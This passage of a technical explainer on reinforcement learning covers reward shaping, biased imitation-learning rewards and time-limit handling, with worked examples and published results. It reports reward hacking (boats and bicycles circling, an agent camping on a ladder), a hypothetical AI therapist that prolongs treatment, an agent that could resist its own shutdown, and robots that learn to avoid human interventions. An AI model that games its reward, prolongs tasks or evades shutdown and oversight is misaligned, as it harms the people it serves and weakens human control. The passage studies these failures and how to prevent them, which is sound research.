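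With discounting, finishing is again the better choice only if the goal bonus exceeds a threshold. If the bicycle covers one metre per step and γ = 0.999, the threshold for a rider next to the goal is roughly 0.32/(1 − 0.999), or about 320. With a smaller bonus, the rider does better to ride straight towards the goal, earning the full point per metre, and then circle just short of it. An agent that has only recently learned to balance may keep circling much farther out, because steering out of a stable circle risks a fall.

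A penalty of 1 point for each metre ridden away from the goal exactly cancels the gain from circling. A penalty of half a point only halves the gain. A step penalty of more than 0.32 points per metre would also make circling lose points, but it could give the agent an incentive to fall over.

### Paying for the change in a score

Equal rewards and charges for distance are a special case of a general rule. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start with a base reward for the task itself and add a shaping reward F. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

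F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so it gains by moving to a more promising state and loses by moving back. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens between every later pair. The sum telescopes, leaving only the two ends:

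γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Without discounting, an agent that returns to its starting state has s_T = s₀, so its shaping rewards sum to zero however long the loop is. With discounting, if the task never ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

Every policy's return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. The gaps between policies also stay the same size, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. This holds for any potential, although a badly chosen one can slow learning. The designer can also multiply Φ by 100 without changing the best policy, which is not true of the bicycle's progress reward.

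They also prove that, if the designer knows nothing more about the task, only shaping rewards of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Any other form changes the best policy in some task, though it may do no harm in others. They trace several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a particular task.

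When γ = 1, the guarantee also requires a final state that every policy reaches and that yields no further reward (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

### A loop of four squares

Four squares, A, B, C and D, form a one-way ring. From D, the agent can either return to A or leave through an exit, which gives a base reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.99.

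The designer tries two shaping rewards. The first is modeled on the bicycle's reward. It gives 1 point for each move that brings the agent closer to the exit and subtracts nothing for the move from D back to A. The second uses a potential equal to minus the number of moves left to the exit, which is −4 at A, −3 at B, −2 at C, −1 at D and 0 at the exit.

| Move | Progress reward | Potential-based, without discounting | Potential-based, γ = 0.99 |
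| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1.03 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| C to D | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| D to A | 0 | −3 | −2.96 |
| D to exit | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A lap earns 3 points under the progress reward and 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0 under the potential-based reward without discounting. The discounted returns from A, including the base reward, are as follows.

| Policy | Base reward only | With progress reward | With potential-based reward |
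| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves at the first chance | 9.70 | 13.64 | 13.70 |
| Goes round once, then leaves | 9.32 | 16.08 | 13.32 |
| Circles forever | 0 | 75.38 | 4.00 |

Under the progress reward, the worst policy scores highest. The agent would leave only if the reward for exiting were more than 73.6. The potential-based reward adds exactly 4 points to every policy's score, so leaving at once still scores highest.

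With discounting, the potential-based reward gives the agent about 0.16 points per lap. The agent still has no reason to circle, because circling forever earns a discounted total of 4 points, and an agent that leaves the loop earns the same 4 points on its way out.

A designer may also leave out γ and reward the change in distance directly. The reward is then the potential-based one plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which in this example is a penalty at each step of 0.01 times the number of moves remaining. The agent still leaves at the first chance, but the penalty adds a small incentive to exit that the theorem doesn't cover, and it could change the best policy in a task with a bad exit.

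### The potential at the end of an episode

When an episode ends, the telescoping sum leaves a remainder of γ^T Φ(s_T), which acts as a terminal reward that the designer didn't choose. If its value depends on where or when the episode ends, it can change the best policy. The potential must therefore be zero in every state that ends the episode, including failure states.

Suppose a car is 20 metres from its destination. It gets a reward of 10 for arriving, −5 for crashing, and 0 for staying parked until a deadline that is part of the task. There is no discounting. The designer uses the negative of the distance to the destination as the potential.

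| Outcome | Base reward | Shaped return, distance used at every ending | Shaped return, zero used at every ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrives | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Stays parked until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Crashes one metre short | −5 | 14 | 15 |

In the middle column, the car keeps 19 points for the distance it covered before the crash, so it scores higher by crashing than by staying parked. The car should set out under the base reward only if its chance of arriving is above one in three, but the faulty shaping makes setting out the better choice even when a crash is certain. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, however it ends, restores the one-in-three threshold.

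The correction gives every outcome the same shaping total, 20, so the shaping points no longer favour any of them. This requires giving the parked car 20 points when the deadline passes and the crashing car an extra point on impact, which looks strange at first.

Even a potential that is the same in every state can do harm if it doesn't drop to zero at the end of the episode, as it does in the correction by De Asis and colleagues. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, the shaping takes away 100 − 99 = 1 point on every ordinary step, so it acts as a plain step penalty.

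### Distance to the exit as a potential

For a vehicle on a road, the natural potential is minus the remaining distance to its exit. Without discounting, the shaping reward for each step is the distance the vehicle covers, which is its speed times the step's duration. A reward for a vehicle's own speed is therefore potential-based shaping, and over a complete trip it adds up to the length of the route.

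Such a reward is harmless when added to a correct objective, and it may be useful. A vehicle that receives a bonus only at its exit gets no feedback until then, while a progress reward gives it feedback at every step. The total shaping reward depends only on where the vehicle starts, regardless of what the other vehicles do, so it also leaves each vehicle's best response to the others unchanged.

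On its own, progress is not an objective. With no base reward underneath, every policy ties. The discounted version makes this exact, because the reward for a step is then

metres covered + (1 − γ) × metres left after the step

On the 700-metre merge road with γ = 0.998, a vehicle parked at the entrance would receive 0.002 × 700 = 1.4 points per step. If it stayed there forever, its discounted total would be 700 points, the same as for a vehicle that drove to the exit.

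A reward based on the average speed of all vehicles is not potential-based. Standing still is the shortest possible loop, since the vehicle ends each step where it began. Without discounting, a potential based on the vehicle's position would give it no reward for standing still. Under the average-speed reward of Cui and colleagues, a stationary vehicle received reward as long as the others kept moving.

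### What shaping cannot repair

Under the theorem, the best policy for the base reward remains the best, even if the designer doesn't want it. For example, Vinitsky and colleagues could add each vehicle's own progress to the shared outflow reward at their bottleneck. This might make learning easier, but a vehicle would still gain as much as before by waiting.

The fix for CoastRunners depends on which part of its reward counts as the base. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. In OpenAI's account, the score was the whole reward, and finishing earned no separate reward. If the targets were added to a correct reward for finishing, the designer can replace them with a potential that rises along the course. If the score is the base reward, adding such a potential leaves the boat circling in the lagoon.

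In the invented example, racing earned 1,000 points and circling earned 1,200. Suppose the potential is −500 at the start of the course, rises to 0 at the finish line, and is zero whenever a run ends. This adds 500 points to both totals, so circling still earns 200 more.

Breaking the rule about endings could get the boat to the finish. If the lagoon had a potential of −400 that still applied when time ran out, circling would gain only 100 points from the shaping, for a total of 1,300, compared with 1,500 for finishing. The leftover potential would act as a 400-point penalty for ending the run in the lagoon. A designer who wants such a penalty should put it in the base reward and choose its size deliberately.

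### When a small reward for a means ruins the policy

The boat and the bicycle received large rewards for progress, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small reward can cause the same problem. Its example has three states, called here the common state, the means and the goal.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
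| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the means with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Means | −1 | Reaches the goal | Remains |
| Goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The task never ends, and the true objective is the average reward per step. The best policy always moves. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, earning −1 per step.

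Suppose the proxy gives a small positive reward x at the means instead of −1. Staying there earns x per step, while going round earns (100 + x)/102, so staying is better once x exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99. Rewarding the means about 1% as much as the goal is therefore enough to make the worst policy optimal. The goal gives far more reward per visit, but the agent then has to wait a long time before it can earn anything again.

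Marklund and colleagues prove their main result for a specific kind of error, in which the proxy mixes the reward of a state with its value. The value of a state measures how much total reward the agent can expect from there on, compared with the long-run average, if it follows the best policy. The means has a low reward but a high value because it is one step from the goal. In the example with M = 100, its value is 97.1 points above that of the common state, and the goal's is 99.0 above it. If the proxy puts a weight of β on value and 1 − β on reward, it is

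proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

apart from a constant and a change of scale, neither of which affects the choice of policy. The condition in their proof gives the exact weight above which the agent stays at the means forever.

| Reward at the goal, M | Chance of reaching the means, ε | Weight on value that ruins the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.5 | Above 58% |
| 100 | 0.1 | Above 12% |
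| 100 | 0.01 | Above 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Above 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Above 0.2% |

When ε is small and M is large, this weight is close to ε + 1/M. So for any positive weight, a large enough M and a small enough ε can make the best policy under the proxy the worst under the true reward. The theorem states this for "sufficiently large" M and "small" ε, and its proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². These bounds are stricter than necessary, since for a weight of 3% they require an M above 10,000, while the table shows that 100 can be enough.

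Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from the example: some states must offer a high reward that the agent cannot collect often, and other states, which the agent can visit often, must have a high value but a reward well below average. In the first row of the table, the agent can return to the goal quickly, and the policy tolerates a much larger error.

The same values would do no harm if used as a potential. An agent that stays at the means would get no shaping reward, because its potential doesn't change. Over T steps without discounting, the shaping adds (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀))/T to the average reward, which shrinks to zero as T grows. The damage in the example comes from rewarding the agent at every step for the value of its state instead of for the change in that value.

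### How human choices produce such rewards

Designers can make this mistake when they write a reward by hand, but it can also arise when an algorithm learns the reward from human choices. In the common method, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the algorithm fits a reward function by assuming that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. They may prefer a clip of a robot with its hand on a door handle to one of a robot facing a wall, although neither robot has achieved anything yet.

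Marklund and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which each clip shows a single move and people judge it by the value of the state it leads to. With unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the algorithm learns the value function plus a constant, so the weight on value is 100%. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then stays at the means for any M above about 1.01. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value. This analysis weakens OpenAI's suggestion that human feedback could have stopped the boat from circling, although people judging entire races would have to guess less about the outcome.

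As evidence, Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Ibarz, Leike and others trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent can return to the top of the ladder any number of times. The learned reward was high there, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate error, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

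They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. If the therapist earns learned reward for each short success, and a cured patient no longer needs it, it can earn the most by repeating the first exercise and never completing the treatment. Similarly, an agent that earns reward for steps towards its own shutdown could earn more by staying on and repeating those steps.

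These cases make the mechanism plausible but do not show how common it is. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that few real reward functions are likely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their explanation fits the games, but they did not measure the weight on value in the learned rewards.

A learned reward can avoid the problem in principle. The optimal advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state, so the best action scores 0 and worse actions score below 0. This equals the base reward with potential-based shaping, averaged over the possible next states, with the value function as the potential. Using it as the reward therefore preserves the best policy. Marklund and colleagues note that a group led by W. Bradley Knox reported this in 2024, but that the group also found that agents did poorly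 in tasks with an ending when the learned advantage was only approximate. This is possibly because good actions score 0, so a small positive error makes them yield reward at every step and gives the agent an incentive to avoid finishing.

### Speed bonuses as a means

Driving in an open network meets the first of Marklund and colleagues' conditions, because a vehicle can reach its exit only once. Whether it meets the second depends on whose speed earns the bonus. If the bonus depends on average speed, a vehicle can stop a few metres before its exit and keep collecting the bonus while others drive past. Its position has a high value, but waiting there does nothing to shorten journeys. If the bonus depends on the vehicle's own speed, the second condition does not hold on a one-way route, because the vehicle must move towards its exit to collect the bonus. The condition still holds where an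 agent can go in circles, as in the warehouse or the lagoon.

The theorem still matches the vehicle case only loosely. A speed bonus is as large at the start of the road as near the exit, so it does not reflect the value of a vehicle's position. The three-state example also differs because its agent can start another round after reaching the goal, whereas a vehicle that exits receives no further reward. The threshold rule is therefore a more direct test for vehicles.

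## Imitation learners biased towards stopping or surviving

An agent can have an incentive to shorten or lengthen its episodes even if nobody wrote one into its reward function. In adversarial imitation learning, for example, the algorithm learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and a fixed formula converts the result into a per-step reward. Some formulas make every reward positive, so the agent may learn to survive, while others make every reward negative, so it may learn to stop, regardless of what the expert did.

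### From classifier to reward

Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of an expert's states and actions. Adversarial imitation learning alternates between training two neural networks, the agent's policy and a classifier called the discriminator. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward increases with D, so training makes its behaviour harder to distinguish from the expert's. The discriminator then trains on the new behaviour. The best-known adversarial algorithm is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016.

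Three formulas for the reward are common.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Never negative |
| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Never positive |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

(Some papers, including the original one on GAIL, define D as the probability that the pair came from the agent, which swaps D and 1 − D in the formulas.)

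All three rewards rise with D, so each is higher for whichever of two actions looks more like the expert's. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that such formulas minimise different measures of the distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's if all episodes have the same length.

If episodes can end early, the sign of the reward matters too. Many implementations give terminal states a value of zero, often implicitly. By the threshold rule, the positive reward −ln(1 − D) then creates a stay incentive, and the negative reward ln D creates an exit incentive.

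Suppose an expert keeps a hopping robot upright for 1,000 steps, and γ = 0.99. If the agent copies the expert perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, so D is 0.5 at every step. With ln D as the reward, the agent gets −0.69 per step, for a discounted total of −69. If the robot instead falls over after ten clumsy steps, each with D = 0.01, the agent gets −4.6 per step but a discounted total of only −44. Falling early therefore scores higher than perfect imitation.

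Further training of the discriminator can't fully correct the opposite bias, towards surviving. If an agent with the reward −ln(1 − D) wastes steps, the discriminator can learn to lower D for them, but their reward never falls below zero. The agent can therefore waste a step without penalty and then collect more reward by repeating a step that the expert also took.

### A detour that scores higher than the expert

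*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A second agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. For each move, the best discriminator outputs the expert's frequency of making that move divided by the sum of both agents' frequencies.

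| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of second agent's moves | D | −ln(1 − D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

(Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477 for the two positive rewards, which are the same values with logarithms to base 10.)

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour returns 2.44, because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice and pays nothing for going back. The expert's route has the higher return only if

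reward for 1 to 2 < (1 − γ²)/γ × reward for 2 to goal

For the expert's route to have the higher return at γ = 0.99, the first move would have to earn less than about 2% of what the last one earns, but it earns 63%. With that ratio, the expert's route has the higher return only when γ is below 0.73, far lower than the values designers normally use.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), another widely used algorithm, uses the formula ln D − ln(1 − D), which removes the detour's advantage because the move back then has a very large negative reward. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low and the rewards are mostly negative at the start of training. Agents may then learn to end episodes early before learning to imitate anything.

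### Biased learners that look skilled

A reward bias that suits the task can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues showed this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so the reward −ln(1 − D) was the same positive number at every step and carried no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000 points on the task's own reward, roughly a third of the expert's score. It also outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly on the expert's actions.

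Orsini and colleagues found the same effect in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, the episode ended early if a robot fell or dropped a pen, so agents that behaved better tended to have longer episodes. When endings had a value of zero, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks. Its advantage disappeared when the algorithm learned a reward for the ending. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the sign of the reward had caused much of the earlier learning.

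A benchmark made up only of survival tasks can't distinguish skill from a bias towards surviving. The two EarlyTerm tests in *DERAIL* can. Each step earns +1 in one test, so the agent should stay as long as possible, and −1 in the other, so it should leave at the first chance. *DERAIL* trained each imitation algorithm on demonstrations from an optimal expert, with 15 random seeds.

| Algorithm | Reward of +1 | Reward of −1 |
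| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL, imitation library | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL, Stable Baselines library | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL, Justin Fu's code | Worse than random | Matches the expert |
| Learning from preferences | Varies from random to expert | Varies from random to expert |

Fu's implementation thus had the opposite bias from the other two implementations of the same algorithm. A researcher who tested all three only on survival tasks would have concluded that Fu's code was defective and the other two were sound.

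The preference-based method, which learns a reward from comparisons of short clips, gave erratic results for a different reason. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored that some led to an early ending. If every step earns the same reward, such clips always tie, so the comparisons contain no information. The reward function therefore kept its random initial values, which determined whether the agent stayed or left.

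### Learning a reward for the ending

Kostrikov and colleagues propose to fix this by letting the discriminator set the value of ending an episode. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, an artificial state that it never leaves. An extra input to the discriminator marks this state, and the other inputs are all zero. The recordings of both the expert and the agent include the absorbing state, so the discriminator can learn whether ending an episode is typical of the expert.

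If the reward in the absorbing state is a, the exit payoff is a/(1 − γ), so by the threshold rule, leaving is better when a exceeds the per-step reward c. The value of a is high when the expert finishes quickly, because the absorbing state is then typical of the expert, and low when the expert never falls over, because only the agent's recordings then contain that state. An agent trained with the same formula can therefore learn to finish in one task and to survive in another.

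In the three-state example, the algorithm adds one absorbing step to each recording. With the reward −ln(1 − D), the expert's route now earns 0.61 for the first move and 0.98 for every step after it, including those in the absorbing state. The detour earns 0.61, 0, 0.61 and then 0.98 per step. The agent no longer gains by taking the detour, because it delays reaching the absorbing state, which gives reward at every step.

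Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another, using demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. With −ln(1 − D) and no reward for endings, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. The full algorithm learned the tasks quickly. This comparison may overstate the effect of the absorbing state, since the pseudocode for the full algorithm also changes the reward formula to ln D − ln(1 − D). In a separate experiment, they ran AIRL with and without the learned reward for endings. They concluded that formulas without a positive bias also need it to prevent early endings.

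The repair can also cause problems in training. Computing a/(1 − γ) directly was much less stable than letting the agent estimate it step by step. At γ = 0.99, the exit payoff is 100a, so a small error in a causes an error 100 times as large in the payoff.

### Neutral rewards and wrong endings

A single absorbing state does not distinguish between endings. If an expert always opens the red door and the episode ends when any door opens, the agent enters the same absorbing state through every door. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) argue in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that the large reward for ending can then outweigh the few steps that distinguish the red door from the others. They also object that the fix requires changing the environment, which isn't always possible.

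They recommend a neutral reward, meaning one that can take either sign, and use ln D − ln(1 − D) without an absorbing state. Their argument assumes an ideal discriminator that gives R for every expert action. Suppose the agent follows the expert until one step before the goal and then alternates forever between wrong actions and expert ones. If wrong actions earn 0, as they do at best under −ln(1 − D), alternating from that point on is worth

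γR/(1 − γ²)

while finishing is worth R. Alternating is better for any γ above 0.618, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 50 times as much. If wrong actions earn −R, alternating is worth −R/(1 + γ), which is always less than finishing. An agent that takes a wrong exit no later than the expert finishes also loses, since its last action earns −R and it has had no more chances to earn R.

Jena and colleagues tested the formulas on five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only success ends the episode. In GoToDoor, going to any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, and the agent must open the red door first to succeed. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table gives the success rate in percent over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs.

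| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −ln(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −ln(1 − D), with D fixed at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ln D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| ln D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for endings | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Jena and colleagues plot episode lengths but do not tabulate them, and the plots support their account of the failures. With −ln(1 − D), episodes ran to the time limit in all five environments. The lengths under ln D and the neutral reward were similar in Empty and DoorKey but clearly different in the environments with wrong endings. In GoToDoor, for example, episodes under ln D were shorter on average but less often successful, as expected if some agents went to the nearest door.

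The fourth row repeats the Hopper experiment with the sign of the reward reversed. An agent that loses 0.69 points per step and has learned nothing about the expert solves Empty every time, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties. Its success rate in GoToDoor is 38% in the table but 25% in the paper's text, which is the rate for an agent that opens one of four doors at random.

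The reward −ln(1 − D) clearly fails, but the advantage of the neutral reward over ln D is less certain. In GoToDoor the difference is about two episodes out of 60, based on only three training runs. The result for the learned reward is also hard to interpret, because Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the algorithm with a training method that, unlike the original's, cannot reuse old experience. Their version reached only 83% in DoorKey, where there is no wrong ending, so part of its shortfall must have another cause.

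None of the five tasks rewards survival, so they can't show whether the neutral reward also avoids early endings in tasks where the agent should keep going. The theoretical argument doesn't settle this either, because it assumes the agent receives R for every expert action. With a real discriminator, a good imitator receives rewards close to 0 and a beginner receives mostly negative ones.

Later results suggest that the problem persists. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compared several reward formulas on simulated robots with fixed episodes of 1,000 steps and on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games with episodes of varying length. The neutral reward did slightly better than −ln(1 − D) on the robots but poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues think its rewards were mostly negative in the games and led agents to end them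 early. In one game, they measured the quantity that the neutral formula uses as its reward, though for agents trained with other formulas. Many of the values were between −1 and 0, which supports their explanation.

### Episodes of fixed length

If every episode has the same length, the sign of the reward no longer gives the agent a reason to stop or survive. Designers can usually arrange this by continuing the simulation after a success or a fall until it reaches a set number of steps. The developers of the imitation library recommend testing imitation and reward-learning algorithms only on such tasks.

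Their main argument applies even to an unbiased algorithm. Someone has to choose the conditions that end an episode, and these conditions reveal so much about the task that learning the sign of the reward can be enough to solve it. A learned reward for endings doesn't prevent this. According to the developers, it only lets all algorithms exploit the clue equally well. Most real tasks contain no such clue, so a good score may be a poor guide to performance on them.

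The library therefore stops with an error by default if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or its preference-based method on episodes of varying length. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from single steps and does not use episode length. Users can switch the check off, which the developers consider reasonable for studying the bias itself or for tasks where the ending reveals little. Their example is a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube, where the episode ends if the robot falls over. They ask users in such cases to disclose that the ending gives the learner a clue.

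Fixed-length episodes slow training. If a beginner at balancing a pole drops it after 20 steps and the episode continues to 500, 96% of the data shows a pole on the floor, where no action makes a difference. Chirra and colleagues didn't use fixed lengths for the MinAtar games because they made performance significantly worse. This could be due to the loss of useful data or the loss of the clue that episode length gives about the reward, and the paper does not separate the two.

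Fixed episode lengths can also make exact imitation impossible. Orsini and colleagues used human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail, in which people stopped when they considered the task done. The agent always had to act for 200 steps, so it could not reproduce the demonstrators' mix of states. They suspect that this affected which reward formula worked best.

### Newer learned rewards

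Some newer methods learn the value of each action directly from the demonstrations, without a separate reward. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found that these methods also often mishandle endings. Their algorithm estimates the value of an absorbing state instead of assuming it is zero, and it did particularly well on tasks with such states. *RAPID* (2025) uses this algorithm, including its treatment of endings, to train camera-guided drones to fly fast.

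Other learned rewards can take either sign. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) improves robot policies with a reward that is positive for the demonstrators' actions, negative for other actions in states the demonstrations cover, and zero in unfamiliar states. In theory, this reward equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, so it should not change the best policy. In the paper's simulated tasks, the robot enters an absorbing state when it succeeds.

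Chirra and colleagues had a language model search for a better formula, which they scored by how closely the trained agent's behaviour matched the expert's. With x for ln D − ln(1 − D), the best one was

0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

where sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped functions. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it still favours survival. But at x = −2, typical of random behaviour, it is only 0.002, compared with 0.13 for −ln(1 − D), so an agent gains almost nothing by surviving without imitating the expert. The search took place on a game in which a player must survive to score. The formula also did well on other games and on the robots with fixed episodes, but the published tests include no task in which the agent has to finish quickly.

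Episode endings can also make an agent too optimistic. *Arrive and Survive (2026)* studies agents that learn to reach goals by comparing each state with the states recorded after it. If half the runs from a risky state crash and the other half reach the goal, the crashed runs leave few later states to learn from, so the risky state can look as good as a safe one. The paper proposes weighting the training data by the probability of survival and adding a survival term to the policy's objective. This correction requires only a signal that a failure has occurred.

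Terminating an episode can create an incentive even when the learned reward is zero everywhere. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions (2026)*, a human expert can stop a robot while it is being fine-tuned from an existing policy, and the training objective includes a term that keeps the robot close to that policy. One experiment set the reward for interventions to zero but let each intervention terminate the episode. The robot still learned to avoid interventions, because termination cut off everything it could have collected afterwards, and its success rate collapsed. The paper instead treats an intervention as truncation, so the learning algorithm still counts the value of the state that would have come next.

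## Time limits treated as real endings

An agent can stall or take a bad exit even with a correct reward function if its learning algorithm handles one kind of episode ending as another. Designers usually cut training episodes off after a fixed number of steps so that the agent restarts often and meets many different situations. If the algorithm treats this truncation as termination, the agent learns as if no reward were available after the cut-off. The opposite error is to include rewards after a real deadline. In both cases the agent learns to maximise a different sum of rewards from the one the designer specified. The behaviour can look like reward misspecification, but the designer has to fix the algorithm rather than the reward.

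### What the algorithm learns from the last step

Most algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of each state's value, the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. When the agent receives a reward r and moves from s to s′, the algorithm shifts V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′), where γV(s′) stands for all the rewards still to come. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the algorithm uses one estimate to improve another.

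On the last step of an episode, the correct target depends on why the episode ended:

- termination: target = r
- truncation: target = r + γV(s′)

When a time limit truncates an episode, V(s′) estimates the reward from the steps that the simulator did not run. No such estimate is needed after termination because there is no further reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point on the last step, γ is 0.99 and V(s′) is 100. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if the episode was truncated and 1 if it terminated.

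### Three agents in a small gridworld

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in a grid with two goals. Reaching the top right cell earns 50 points and reaching the bottom left cell earns 20. Each move costs 1 point, and staying in place costs nothing. Every episode starts in a random cell and stops after three steps, or earlier if the agent reaches a goal. They trained three agents with γ = 0.99:

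- The standard agent treats the limit as termination and cannot tell how much time is left.
- The time-aware agent also treats the limit as termination, but it learns separate values for each number of steps left.
- The bootstrapping agent treats the limit as truncation.

The standard agent sometimes visits a cell with time to spare and sometimes on its last step. About one move in three runs into the limit, and the target then leaves out the value of the next cell. For any cell that doesn't border a goal, the agent therefore learns an average of the two targets:

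V(s) = −1 + 2/3 × 0.99 × V(next cell)

In a cell next to a goal, the final move always succeeds, so the value is 50 − 1 = 49 or 20 − 1 = 19. The other values below follow from these rules and apply to cells where the smaller goal is too far away to affect the value.

| Moves to the 50-point goal | Standard | Time-aware, 3 steps left | Time-aware, 1 step left | Bootstrapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
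| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 |

The standard agent learns the wrong values whether or not the time limit is part of the task. Consider a cell four moves from the goal when the agent has three steps left. The agent cannot reach the goal in time, so the cell is worth 0 if the limit is part of the task. Without a limit, it is worth 44.6. The standard agent learns a value of 12.0, so it heads for the goal and loses 3 points, while the time-aware agent stays where it is.

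The standard agent also undervalues distant rewards. Pardo and colleagues describe it as always heading for the closest goal, but by their formula it would prefer the 50-point goal if that goal were at most two moves farther away than the smaller one. The bootstrapping agent always heads for the 50-point goal. Even next to the smaller goal, it would do better to go to the larger one if that were no more than 23 moves away.

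The right repair depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, as in a timed race, the agent's observation has to include the remaining time, because the same position is worth less when time is short. If the limit only makes training more convenient, the algorithm has to bootstrap from the value of the last state.

### A training limit learned as death

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point for each step on which it stays upright, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. It can also dive forward, which earns 80 points for the extra distance but ends the task with a fall. Walking forever is worth 100 points after discounting, so the robot should never dive.

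The designer trains it in episodes of 200 steps, and the algorithm treats the 200th step as termination. However well the robot walks, one step in 200 now appears to kill it. If the robot cannot see the clock and its states look alike throughout the episode, the learned value of walking satisfies

V = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V

which gives about 67. Diving for 80 points looks better, and the robot learns to dive. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the learned value is 91 and the robot keeps walking. The change occurs at a limit of about 396 steps.

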